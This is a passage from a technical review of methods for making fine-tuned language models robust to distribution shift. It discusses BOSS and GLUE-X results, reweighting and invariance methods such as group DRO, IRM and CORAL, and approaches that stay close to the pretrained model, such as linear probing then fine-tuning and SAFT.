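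The AdvCivil result fits what FreeLB was designed to do. Yuan and colleagues made the set by adding typos and distracting sentences to Civil Comments, and three annotators removed examples whose label had changed or that no longer made sense. But AdvCivil has only 823 comments, so the gain is 50 more correct answers. On Implicit Hate, which has 21,480 tweets, FreeLB's 1.6-point loss means about 330 more mistakes.

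Whether FreeLB beats plain fine-tuning on toxicity therefore depends on how the test sets are weighted. It is 1.2 points ahead if the three sets count equally, but 1.3 points behind if every comment counts equally. Weighting the sets equally makes sense when each stands for a different kind of shift, but a developer who expects mostly ordinary tweets would care more about the per-comment figure.

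AdvCivil is also unusual because models that did better on Civil Comments, the training source, tended to do worse on its attacked comments. Yuan and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the size of plainly fine-tuned models and the amount of training. FreeLB lost 1.5 points on Civil Comments, so part of its gain on AdvCivil may reflect the same pattern.

Results on ContractNLI are doubtful evidence for any method. Its premises are whole contracts, on average more than 80 times as long as those in MultiNLI. T0-3B and T5-3B, two larger models that Yuan and colleagues prompted without fine-tuning, both scored exactly 46.29 there, most likely because both gave the same label to every pair. FreeLB scored 40.94, which improved on plain fine-tuning's 37.06 but was still below what a model could apparently get without reading the contract.

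A better reason to try FreeLB is its record on entity recognition and question answering. It beat plain fine-tuning by 2.8 points on E-NER, 2.3 on WNUT, 2.1 on SearchQA and 1.3 on NewsQA, and did slightly better on both training sources. But it lost 2.4 points on CoNLL and is slower to train. FreeLB is worth testing for developers who have spare computing time and data like the text they expect, but the BOSS averages give little reason to adopt it without such a test.

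### Focal loss and label smoothing

These two methods changed most scores very little. Focal loss has the worse average change of the two, mainly because its score on CoNLL fell from 69.1 to 61.0. Without CoNLL, its average change is +0.11. It also beat plain fine-tuning on eight of the fifteen OOD sets. Yuan and colleagues write that only FreeLB helped on more than half of the datasets, which is true when the five ID sets are also counted.

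The two methods help little against the shifts in BOSS and do little harm on most of them. This is roughly what one would expect, because neither gives the model any information about which features are reliable.

FreeLB, focal loss and label smoothing all scored higher than plain fine-tuning on SST, AdvCivil, ContractNLI, E-NER, WNUT and NewsQA, and lower on Implicit Hate, ToxiGen, CoNLL and AdvQA. Yuan and colleagues take such patterns as a sign that how much these methods help depends on the dataset. Perhaps, for some distribution shifts, any method that prevents overfitting helps.

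The methods may appear to help and hurt on the same datasets because they are all compared with the same plain fine-tuning score. If the plain model happened to do badly on NewsQA, every method would appear to help there, and if it happened to do well on CoNLL, every method would appear to hurt there. Agreement between methods is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each had its own baseline run.

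### What went wrong with EDA and the bias ensemble

EDA made little difference on sentiment, where it raised accuracy on Amazon by 0.7 points and lowered average accuracy across the three OOD sets by about the same amount. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell sharply, from 89.4 to 65.6 on ordinary held-out pairs and from 63.3 to 46.4 on WANLI. Some of this damage was predictable, because random edits can easily reverse the correct label of an inference pair.

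EDA's 9.2-point gain on ContractNLI is the largest in the table. It scored 46.25 there, one correct answer fewer than T0-3B and T5-3B. The most likely explanation is that the EDA model had also started to give nearly every contract the same label. Anyone who looked only at the ContractNLI column would pick EDA as the best robustness method for inference, even though it lost almost 24 points on the task it was trained for.

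All four of EDA's toxicity results match plain fine-tuning to the second decimal place, which would be surprising for a separate training run. The resulting ties in median and average therefore provide little evidence about whether random edits help toxicity models.

The bias ensemble scored below plain fine-tuning on every set except SemEval, where it scored 5.1 points higher. It scored 45.5 points lower on WANLI and 40.2 lower on Amazon, the source of its training data. Bias ensembles usually reduce ID accuracy somewhat, but the drop on MultiNLI was 11.7 points, compared with 1.2 for the bias product in Clark and colleagues' own experiments. The BOSS result is good evidence that a bias ensemble can fail badly on a new task, but weaker evidence about an ensemble built around a shortcut the developer knows well.

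The bias ensemble's results also show that the difference between ID and OOD scores, a common measure of robustness, can mislead. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, lists this difference and the OOD score itself as two measures from Yuan and colleagues. On sentiment, plain fine-tuning scores 90.9 on ID data and averages 57.5 on OOD data, a difference of 33 points. The bias ensemble scores 50.7 and 53.4. Judged by the difference alone, it would look perfectly robust, although it is worse than plain fine-tuning on both kinds of data.

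### Later work on BOSS

Researchers have since used BOSS to test methods that Yuan and colleagues did not try. *SAFT* (2024) uses all five tasks to compare a new fine-tuning method with plain fine-tuning and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. *Directional Gradient Projection for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2025) uses the sentiment task.

These later comparisons have their own baselines, which can differ considerably from the original one. In *Directional Gradient Projection*, a plainly fine-tuned T5 model scored 85.6 on Amazon and averaged 53.1 on DynaSent, SemEval and SST. Yuan and colleagues reported 90.9 and 57.5. The two OOD averages differ by more than four points, several times FreeLB's average gain. It would therefore be a mistake to compare a new method's score from one paper with a plain fine-tuning score from another, even on the same BOSS task.

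### The design of GLUE-X

Yang and colleagues built GLUE-X by adding OOD tests to eight of the nine GLUE tasks, keeping the original training data.

| GLUE training set | What the model judges | OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | IMDB, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart |
| MultiNLI | Inference between two sentences | MultiNLI mismatched, SNLI, SICK |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | SciTail, HANS |
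| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | NewsQA, converted to this format |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | QQP, Twitter |
| QQP | Whether two questions are paraphrases | MRPC, Twitter |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | SICK |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | Grammar Test |

Yang and colleagues count fifteen OOD datasets, some of which serve more than one task. Most already existed, but the team made Grammar Test from 304,277 items in high-school English exams, treating correct answers as acceptable sentences and wrong answers as unacceptable ones.

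GLUE-X has milder shifts than BOSS. For instance, it includes the "mismatched" part of MultiNLI, which comes from the same project as the training data but covers other genres. Yuan and colleagues left this part out of BOSS because they thought it too similar to the rest of MultiNLI, and they criticise GLUE-X for choosing datasets mainly by popularity. The choice of datasets greatly affects the results. After plain fine-tuning on MultiNLI, T5-base averages 73.8 on the three OOD sets in GLUE-X and 45.5 on the three in BOSS.

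GLUE-X also has a human baseline. Annotators saw instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then labelled 1,000 examples from each OOD set. Their average score was 87.1 on the original data and 80.1 on the new data, a relative fall of about 8%, compared with an average of about 20% for fine-tuned models. Yang and colleagues describe the human scores for three tasks as provisional. Because people also scored lower on the new data, some of the models' loss may come from harder examples or from labels that follow slightly different rules, and no training method could be expected to recover all of it.

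Grammar Test probably has this problem. One of its unacceptable examples is the exchange "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't". Each sentence could pass as grammatical by itself, but they don't fit together. A model trained on CoLA has learned to judge single sentences, so Grammar Test changes part of the task as well as the source of the text.

### The GLUE-X comparison of training strategies

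Most of the work on GLUE-X compares pretrained models with one another. Yang and colleagues also compared three ways of training the same model:

- **Fine-tuning** updates all of the model's weights, along with those of the new classifier on top.
- **Linear probing** freezes the pretrained model and trains only the classifier.
- **Linear probing then fine-tuning** trains the classifier first and then updates everything, so that full training does not begin with a random classifier that could disrupt the pretrained features.

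Yang and colleagues illustrate the comparison with RoBERTa-base on MultiNLI. Linear probing did worse than fine-tuning on both ID and OOD data, although earlier research on images had found that it could do better under a large shift. They suggest that frozen features are less adequate for language tasks because these tasks are more complex. The two-stage method did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on the OOD data.

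This experiment is a weak basis for a general conclusion because it covers only one task and one fairly small backbone, and a slight difference could come from the particular training run. However, Yang and colleagues sensibly chose both training settings and checkpoints by ID performance, so they did not tune any strategy on the OOD sets. If anything, the result mildly favours changing how one fine-tunes.

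### What the two suites leave untested

BOSS and GLUE-X were used to test entirely different robustness methods, so the results support a much narrower claim than the one people sometimes make, that robustness methods fail on both suites.

| Method | BOSS | GLUE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Random word edits (EDA) | Three tasks | Not tested |
| Adversarial training (FreeLB) | Five tasks | Not tested |
| Label smoothing and focal loss | Five tasks | Not tested |
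| Bias ensembles | Three tasks | Not tested |
| Linear probing then fine-tuning | Not tested | Illustrated on one task, with a slight gain |
| Group reweighting, such as group DRO | Not tested | Not tested |
| Invariance methods, such as invariant risk minimisation | Not tested | Not tested |

There is a good case for plain fine-tuning over the five methods in BOSS. It is simpler than any of them and takes no more compute, and a developer who had picked one of them in advance would have gained at most a point on average. The case is strongest against label smoothing and focal loss, which Yuan and colleagues tested on every task and which changed most scores by less than two points. For EDA and bias ensembles, the results are mainly a reason not to use them on tasks that do not suit them.

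Both suites treat each training set as a single source, but some of the labels that group-based methods need are available. Yuan and colleagues merged Amazon reviews from 29 product categories, MultiNLI records ten genres, and Civil Comments has labels for 24 kinds of identity that a comment may target. A researcher could restore those labels, train a group-based method on the same examples and test it on the same OOD sets.

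## The case for group and domain labels: reweighting and invariance

The comparisons on BOSS and GLUE-X left out every method that uses group or domain labels, though there is a good argument that these methods are the most likely to help. Plain fine-tuning cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real clue, because both lower the average loss. Labels showing which examples contain the shortcut, or which source each example came from, can help separate the two.

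In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) divided MultiNLI into six groups by the correct label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. A plainly fine-tuned model classified 82.4% of all test pairs correctly, but its accuracy varied widely between groups.

| Correct label | With a negation word | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 94.5% | 77.0% |
| Entailment | 80.4% | 86.1% |
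| Neutral | 67.9% | 81.8% |

One would expect this from a model that treats "no" or "never" as a sign of contradiction. Accuracy is 17.5 points higher on contradictions that contain such a word and 13.9 points lower on neutral pairs that do. Neutral pairs with a negation word make up only about 1% of the training data, so mistakes on them barely affect the average loss.

The kind of shift the labels are meant to help with matters a good deal. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets, distinguishes two kinds. In a subpopulation shift, the test data contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions. In domain generalisation, the test data come from new domains, such as new reviewers. Group DRO was meant for the first kind and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for the second. The shifts in BOSS are mostly of the second kind.

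### Group DRO

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, replaced the average loss with the loss of the group where the model does worst. If group g has n_g examples, the objective is

min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss on any mixture of the groups is at most the loss on the worst group, so a model with low worst-group loss does well however the group proportions change.

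An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Theirs gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and adjusts the weights gradually:

1. Measure the current average loss L_g of each group.
2. Multiply each q_g by exp(ν · L_g), where ν sets how fast the weights move. Then divide all the weights by their sum.
3. Update the model to reduce Σ q_g · L_g.

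Suppose a toxicity dataset has 900 comments that mention no religion and 100 that mention one. Both groups start with a weight of 0.5, ν is 0.5, and the average loss is 0.2 on the large group and 1.2 on the small one. Step 2 multiplies the weights by exp(0.1) = 1.105 and exp(0.6) = 1.822, which gives 0.553 and 0.911. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.378 and 0.622.

The model is then trained to reduce the weighted loss, 0.378 × 0.2 + 0.622 × 1.2 = 0.82, while the plain average is 0.30. Each comment in the small group now counts about 15 times as much as one in the large group. If the losses stayed the same, another round would raise the small group's weight to 0.73. The weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

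The method adds less than 5% to the running time, so it is much faster than FreeLB. Its main drawback is that it needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on MultiNLI with BERT, using the six groups above.

| Method and passes through the training data | Worst-group accuracy in training | Worst-group accuracy in testing | Average accuracy in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
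| Plain fine-tuning, 20 passes | 99.9% | 65.7% | 82.5% |
| Group DRO, 20 passes | 99.0% | 66.4% | 82.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning, 3 passes | 78.6% | 66.0% | 82.8% |
| Group DRO, 3 passes | 83.3% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

With three passes over the training data, group DRO gained 11.7 points on the worst group and lost 1.4 on average. With 20 passes, the gain almost disappeared. By then both models fitted nearly every training pair, even in the worst group, so there was little training loss left for group DRO to reweight. Three passes is a standard setting for BERT, so developers could get the benefit with their usual training length. A strong penalty on large model weights had a similar effect to early stopping on two image datasets, but it did not help BERT.

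### Balancing the groups

A simpler way to use the same labels is to sample every group equally often during otherwise plain fine-tuning. On MultiNLI, this did not improve worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues tuned all the methods on validation data and measured 64.8% with balanced sampling, 66.4% with plain fine-tuning and 77.7% with group DRO.

They suspect that balancing overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others. That group, entailments with a negation word, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs. If the six groups were sampled equally, the model would see each of those pairs about 23 times in a pass of the usual length. Balancing also fixes the weights in advance, while group DRO can move weight away from a small group once the model has learned it.

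Some kinds of balancing need no group labels. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) describes a proposal by Idrissi and colleagues to balance only the classes. A developer either discards examples from the larger classes or samples all classes equally often, and then trains as usual. This can improve worst-group accuracy when the neglected groups belong mostly to a rare class. It would help much less on MultiNLI, whose three labels are about equally common.

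### Just Train Twice

Labelling every training example by group is expensive, so Liu and colleagues tried to find the neglected examples from the model's own mistakes. Just Train Twice works in two stages:

1. Train a model in the plain way for a limited number of steps, and record which training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a second model from the start on a dataset that contains each of those examples several times and every other example once.

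If the first model misclassifies 1,000 of 10,000 examples and the developer includes each of them six times in the new dataset, they make up 40% of it instead of 10%. The developer has to stop training the first model early, because a model that had learned the whole training set would leave no misclassified examples to repeat.

| Method | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
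|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 67.9% | 82.4% | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 72.6% | 78.6% | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO | 77.7% | 81.4% | 69.9% | 88.9% |

On CivilComments, the method nearly matched group DRO on the worst group and did better on average. On MultiNLI the trade-off was poor, with a gain of 4.7 points on the worst group and a loss of 3.8 on average.

The difference probably comes from how well mistakes identify the worst group. On CivilComments, that group made up 7.8% of the first model's mistakes and 0.9% of the training data. On MultiNLI, the figures were 2.2% and 1.0%, so nearly all of the repeated examples came from other groups. Like focal loss, the method can also emphasise mislabelled examples.

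Just Train Twice still needs group labels in the validation set, which Liu and colleagues used to choose the number of steps and repetitions. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on one image dataset and from 81.1% to 40.6% on another. Someone therefore has to know which groups matter before training starts, but can label far fewer examples.

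In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen (2022) proposed training the feature extractor on one part of the data and retraining the classifier on another. The method compared well with group DRO and Just Train Twice on image and text tasks, and it has only one setting of its own to tune.

### Penalties for differences between domains: CORAL and IRM

Reweighting changes how much each example counts. CORAL and IRM instead add a penalty that discourages the model from using features that behave differently across domains.

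CORAL compares the outputs of the network's last layer before the classifier, which serve as its features. For domains a and b, with mean features m_a and m_b and covariance matrices C_a and C_b, a penalty of this kind has the form

λ · (‖m_a − m_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖²)

where λ sets its strength. If a feature averages 0.9 on reviews of headphones and 0.2 on reviews of novels, it adds 0.49 to the first term. Training then pushes the two averages together. This is useful if the feature mostly reflects product vocabulary. But if people simply like their headphones more than their novels, a good sentiment feature should have different averages, and the penalty makes it worse.

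IRM allows the features to have different averages, but requires their relation to the label to stay the same. It looks for features Φ on which a single classifier β is the best possible one in every training domain, or "environment". Enforcing this exactly is difficult, so in practice developers minimise

(1/E) · Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ, β) + λ · ‖∇_β Rₑ(Φ, β)‖² ]

where E is the number of environments and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The second term is the squared gradient of that loss with respect to the classifier. It is zero when no small change to the classifier would improve it in that environment.

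For example, suppose the classifier is a single coefficient on a feature whose mean square is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The best coefficient is 1.0 in one environment and 0.5 in the other. With equal amounts of data from each, plain training converges to 0.75, where the gradients in the two environments are −0.25 and +0.25. These average to zero, so training stops there. IRM squares the gradients before averaging them, which gives a penalty of 0.0625λ. To remove that penalty, the network has to change the feature or stop using it.

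Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to solve the problem with plain training directly. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version can miss the relevant invariance, even in very simple problems like those that motivated IRM. It can then do worse than plain training in new environments. They also found it extremely sensitive to which examples are sampled.

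### The text results in WILDS

Koh and colleagues compared CORAL, IRM and group DRO with plain training. For text they used DistilBERT, a small encoder. They chose the settings on validation data with a shift similar to the one in the test data.

The CivilComments dataset in WILDS has 448,000 online comments, each labeled for mentions of eight demographic identities. Combining each identity with the toxic and non-toxic labels gives 16 overlapping groups, and the score is the accuracy on the worst group. The Amazon dataset has 539,502 reviews, and the model predicts each review's star rating. No reviewer appears in both training and testing, and the score is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers. A third dataset tests code completion on new software projects.

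| Method | CivilComments, worst group | Amazon, 10th percentile of reviewers | Python code, class and method names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 53.8 ± 0.8 | 67.9 ± 0.1 |
| CORAL | 65.6 ± 1.3 | 52.9 ± 0.8 | 65.9 ± 0.1 |
| IRM | 66.3 ± 2.1 | 52.4 ± 0.8 | 64.3 ± 0.2 |
| Group DRO | 70.0 ± 2.0 | 53.3 ± 0.0 | 65.9 ± 0.1 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across at least three runs. On CivilComments, all three methods did much better than plain training, but none did better on the other two datasets.

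Group DRO's 14-point gain on CivilComments is far too large to be explained by the choice of random seed, but it is weaker evidence for demographic labels than it appears. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains from CORAL and IRM to their code, which sampled minority groups more often, and not to the methods' penalties. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the toxic and non-toxic comments gives about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO. A developer without demographic labels may therefore be able to get much of the benefit.

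In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, group DRO made about 370 more mistakes than plain fine-tuning per 10,000 comments. The extra mistakes may well be acceptable in a moderation system that would otherwise perform much worse on comments about one religion than on the rest, but someone who only cares about overall accuracy should prefer plain fine-tuning.

The differences on Amazon are tiny. The test set averages 75 reviews per reviewer, so one more correct prediction for a typical reviewer adds 1.3 points, more than twice the gap between plain training and group DRO. Koh and colleagues also found similar results for the worst-served reviewers whether or not they were new. Unfamiliar reviewers therefore don't seem to be the main problem, and some people's ratings are hard to predict from what they write.

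Restoring the product categories in BOSS's Amazon data may not help much. Koh and colleagues considered a sentiment test with shifts between product categories, but left it out of WILDS because accuracy did not drop appreciably. If a model already handles new categories well, methods that use category labels have little room to improve it.

Later results on Amazon are not much better. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists LISA, a data augmentation method, as the best on the WILDS leaderboard. LISA scored 54.7 at the 10th percentile, against 54.2 for plain training, but its average accuracy was lower, at 70.7% against 72.0%. The paper also reports that methods using unlabelled data from the test domains frequently failed to beat strong plain training in WILDS 2.0, a 2022 extension of the benchmark.

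### Why the weights can stop mattering

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) offer a mathematical explanation for some of these disappointing results. They study any algorithm that minimises a weighted loss over the training examples, whether the weights are fixed or change during training. Such algorithms include group balancing by weights, group DRO and the second stage of Just Train Twice.

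The argument is easiest to see in a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Suppose the model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and two training examples with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and targets 1 and −1. Each update adds multiples of the two inputs to the parameters, so the third parameter stays at zero. The only reachable parameters that fit both examples are (1, −1, 0), and training converges to them whatever positive weights the examples are given.

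The weights do affect how quickly the model converges. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.5, each step multiplies the error on the first example by 0.55 and the error on the second by 0.95. After ten steps, the errors are 0.003 and 0.60, whereas with equal weights both would be 0.06. After 200 steps, both errors are below 0.0001 with either weighting. The choice of weights therefore makes a large difference to the model if training stops after ten steps, but not if it continues long enough.

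Classification is slightly different, because the usual loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident and its parameters grow without limit. In a linear classifier, however, the direction of the parameters converges, and the decision boundary approaches the one that leaves the widest gap to the nearest training examples. Reweighting the examples does not change that boundary.

For models trained without regularisation, the main results need several conditions:

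- The model is linear, or for numerical prediction it may be a very wide, fully connected neural network.
- The training inputs are linearly independent, so that the model can fit every label. For a wide network, the condition applies to the gradients of its output at the start of training.
- Each example's weight settles at a value above zero.
- The learning rate is small and training continues for long enough.

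Regularisation can let reweighting make a substantial difference, but only if it is strong enough to keep the model from fitting the training data closely. With a penalty on how far the parameters move from their starting point, a reweighted wide regression network can differ from one trained without reweighting. But if its training loss falls below ε, the two networks' predictions differ by at most order √ε. Zhai and colleagues prove a related result for wide classification networks.

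The theorems don't show that group DRO is useless for BERT, because BERT is neither linear nor infinitely wide, and developers usually fine-tune it for only a few passes. They are consistent with Sagawa and colleagues' results on MultiNLI, where group DRO's advantage was large after three passes and nearly gone after 20. Early stopping doesn't fully solve the problem, though. Zhai and colleagues point out that reweighting failed to beat plain training in most of the realistic tests in WILDS, even with early stopping.

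The conditions also suggest two possible improvements. Discarding examples from large groups sets their weights to zero, so the model no longer has to fit them and can reach a different solution. Changing the loss can also help. Zhai and colleagues discuss losses that require a wider margin on small groups, and a loss for linear classifiers under which the example weights still affect the final boundary.

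### How many environments IRM needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM, which is not a reweighting method, on an idealised problem with two kinds of features. Invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while environmental features have a relation that varies. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from IRM's objective rather than a shortage of examples.

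When the data are a linear function of the features, IRM finds the predictor that uses only invariant features if there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, its solution also relies on environmental features.

IRM can rely on environmental features when it is trained on too few environments. Suppose that on one review site, a mention of fast delivery goes with positive reviews, and a mention of a gift has no relation to the rating. On another site the roles are reversed, and the correlation is equally strong. Neither feature is reliable by itself, but their sum predicts the rating equally well on both sites, so the same coefficient is best on both and the sum meets IRM's invariance requirement. A third site where neither feature is related to the rating would rule out the sum, but with three such features, a fourth site would be needed.

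Below the threshold, IRM can fail badly. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy IRM's requirement and still make fewer training errors than the invariant predictor, if those features are informative enough. Real text has a very large number of environmental features. Nobody can count them, but MultiNLI's ten genres are almost certainly too few environments.

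Having many environments may not be enough either, because neural networks aren't linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a non-linear predictor that uses only invariant features on texts close to the training environments and all features elsewhere. Its penalty is almost zero because nearly all of the training data fall in the first region. In a sufficiently different environment, it behaves like a plainly trained model, and if the environmental correlations reverse there, it gets almost everything wrong.

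This result proves that such predictors exist, but not that ordinary training would find one. Still, it makes a low IRM penalty poor evidence that a model will do well on a new source. The penalty is also uninformative once a model fits all its training data, because the loss and its gradient are then close to zero in every environment, whatever features the model uses.

### When domain labels help at test time

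Group DRO, CORAL and IRM use domain labels only during training, so the model sees just the text at test time. Zhu, Deng and colleagues argue that discarding domain information at test time is often a mistake. They compare plain training on all domains together (pooled training) with a model whose input also includes a description of the domain, in both training and testing.

The description can help when the same text should get different labels in different domains, which they call posterior drift. If one rule is best in every domain, a flexible enough model loses nothing by ignoring the domain. They think this is true of many standard image datasets, where a drawing of a dog and a photograph of a dog are both labeled "dog". That would explain why pooled training was so hard to beat in DomainBed, the image comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

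When labels are opinions, they can depend on the person as well as the text. Suppose half of all reviewers are lenient and half are strict, and both write "works fine" equally often. The lenient ones give five stars 90% of the time and four stars otherwise, and the strict ones do the opposite. A model given only the text can predict the rating correctly at most half the time, while a model also given the reviewer's type can be right 90% of the time. Group DRO can't close this gap, because its model still has to predict the same rating for both types.

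Zhu, Deng and colleagues prove a general version:

best pooled error − best informed error ≥ γ · ε / 2

Here γ is the smallest gap in probability between the two most likely labels given the domain description, and ε is the chance that two descriptions drawn at random for the same text lead to different answers. In the example, γ is 0.8 and ε is 0.5, so the formula guarantees an advantage of at least 20 points, and the actual advantage is 40 points.

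In a test on Amazon reviews, the model also read 20 other reviews by the same person, without the ratings. Average accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4%, and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. Both models used the same newer encoder, which can read long inputs. The gain is small, at about one more correct prediction per 75 reviews at the 10th percentile, and the pooled model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs. But accuracy did improve, on a test where CORAL, IRM and group DRO all did slightly worse than plain training.

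Their other text result shows a much larger effect. On a sentiment dataset where annotators often disagreed, BERT's accuracy rose from 49.1% to 90.5% when it also received a profile of the annotator. Group DRO scored 49.1%, IRM 48.1% and CORAL 48.4%. Demographics alone seem unlikely to predict opinions this well. The profile has twelve fields, including age, income, region and politics, which together may come close to identifying a person. Zhu, Deng and colleagues do not say whether the test annotators also appear in the training data. If they do, the model may have learned the habits of particular people, and the gain could be far smaller for new annotators.

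Even a reliable gain of this kind would be hard to reproduce on BOSS. A model can learn how a reviewer's other reviews relate to their ratings because the training data contain more than a thousand reviewers. BOSS's sentiment model trains only on Amazon reviews, so it would not have learned to use a label identifying a test example as a tweet.

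## The case for staying close to the pretrained model

Group and domain labels help a model learn the right things from its training set. Some researchers argue instead that a pretrained model already has much of what it needs for unfamiliar text, and that plain fine-tuning damages it. On this view, a robustness method should limit how far training moves the model from its starting point. Yuan and colleagues tested no such method in their comparison on BOSS.

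### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Plain fine-tuning trains the pretrained network together with a new classifier on top, called the head, which normally starts with random weights. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, traced poor out-of-distribution performance to training the network alongside a random head. While the head is still inaccurate, the features change to compensate for it, in ways that suit only the training data.

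Their analysis uses the simplest model with both parts, f(x) = vᵀBx, where the matrix B computes the features and v is the head. For example, suppose x₁ measures praise in the standard language of product reviews, x₂ measures praise in slang, and the correct sentiment score is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies this feature by v, so the model only needs v = 2 to be right about every text. The training reviews contain no slang, so x₂ is always zero. The result depends on how the developer trains the model:

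- **Linear probing** freezes b₁ and b₂ and trains only v, which reaches 2. The model is right about slang too, although it never saw any.
- **Plain fine-tuning** from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With very small steps, they stop at v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The gradient for b₂ is a multiple of x₂, so b₂ stays at 1. The model is right about every review but scores each unit of slang praise at 1.25 instead of 2.
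- **Linear probing then fine-tuning** starts the second stage from v = 2. The model already fits the training data, so b₁ stays at 1 and the slang score stays correct.

Stopping plain fine-tuning early would not help, because v never rises above 1.25. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that, even with perfect pretrained features, a model that starts from a random head has some OOD error at every point in training if the new inputs vary in directions missing from the training data. Their lower bound on the error grows with the distance between the starting head and the ideal one, and shrinks as the pretrained features get worse. Starting from the linear-probing head gives zero OOD error throughout, but they could prove this only for perfect features.

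Their experiments, all on images, fit the theory well. Across ten shifts, OOD accuracy averaged 59.3% with plain fine-tuning, 66.2% with linear probing and 68.9% with the two-stage method, which also had the best ID accuracy. The movement of features on a dataset of animal photographs fits the theory less well. Plain fine-tuning moved the features of OOD images nearly 90% as far as those of ID images, whereas in the linear model the missing directions do not move at all. The two-stage method moved both sets of features less than a fifteenth as far as plain fine-tuning did.

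### Training the head first on text

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, tested the two-stage method on RoBERTa-base and found a second reason why it preserves features. Linear probing makes the head's weights much larger. On RTE, it raised their overall size from 0.78 to 31.0, while plain fine-tuning left it at 0.78. The same change in the features then has about 40 times the effect on the output, so the features need to change less to fit the training data.

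The larger head also makes a model overconfident. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy on RTE was 64 percentage points with the two-stage method and 53 with plain fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which divides the outputs by a constant chosen on validation data, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26.

Tomihari and Sato report that the two-stage method beat plain fine-tuning on both ID and OOD data in BOSS's sentiment task, with 3,000 training reviews. Some of the difference may come from the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They tuned it for each method on validation data and chose a rate for the second stage that was a tenth of the rate for plain fine-tuning.

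The method also helped in other tests on text, but the gains were small compared with the 9.6 points on images. Yang and colleagues found a small gain in their illustration on GLUE-X, and the gains were 0.1 and 0.4 points in a later comparison using RoBERTa-large, described below.

The likely reason, as Yang and colleagues suggested, is that frozen features are less adequate for language tasks. Kumar and colleagues' argument is strongest when linear probing already does well on new data. In *SAFT*, DeBERTa-large with only its head trained averaged 42.1 on BOSS's three OOD sets for entity recognition, while plain fine-tuning averaged 54.6. A model whose frozen features perform this poorly has to change them substantially, so preserving them can't be the only aim.

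### Updating a small share of the weights: SAFT

SAFT (sparse adaptation for fine-tuning) freezes nearly all of the network. Before training, it computes the gradient of the loss for every weight, averages it over the training examples, and selects the weights whose average is largest in absolute value. Only those weights are trained. If a weight's gradients on two examples are +5 and −5, the average is zero and the weight stays frozen. A weight with gradients of +1 and +1 ranks higher because its gradients have the same sign and don't cancel.

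On BOSS, *SAFT* uses DeBERTa-large for entity recognition and T5-large for the other four tasks. The middle columns of the table give average scores on each task's three OOD sets. The table also includes LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, for comparison.

| Task | Plain fine-tuning | SAFT, best share | SAFT, 0.1% of weights | LoRA, best setting | ID change, SAFT at best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
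| Sentiment | 56.15 | 58.29 | 58.27 | 57.71 | −1.60 |
| Toxicity | 65.23 | 66.66 | 64.92 | 64.77 | −0.12 |
| Inference | 46.21 | 48.18 | 47.02 | 46.77 | −2.60 |
| Entity recognition | 54.6 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 56.6 | −2.8 |
| Question answering | 50.85 | 52.40 | 51.51 | 51.98 | −0.25 |

The main results use the "best share" column, where the share was picked using the OOD scores. The paper describes these results as the best OOD performance, and in every task the chosen share has the highest OOD average of the three tried (0.025%, 0.05% and 0.1%). LoRA had the same advantage, but plain fine-tuning has no such setting to choose.

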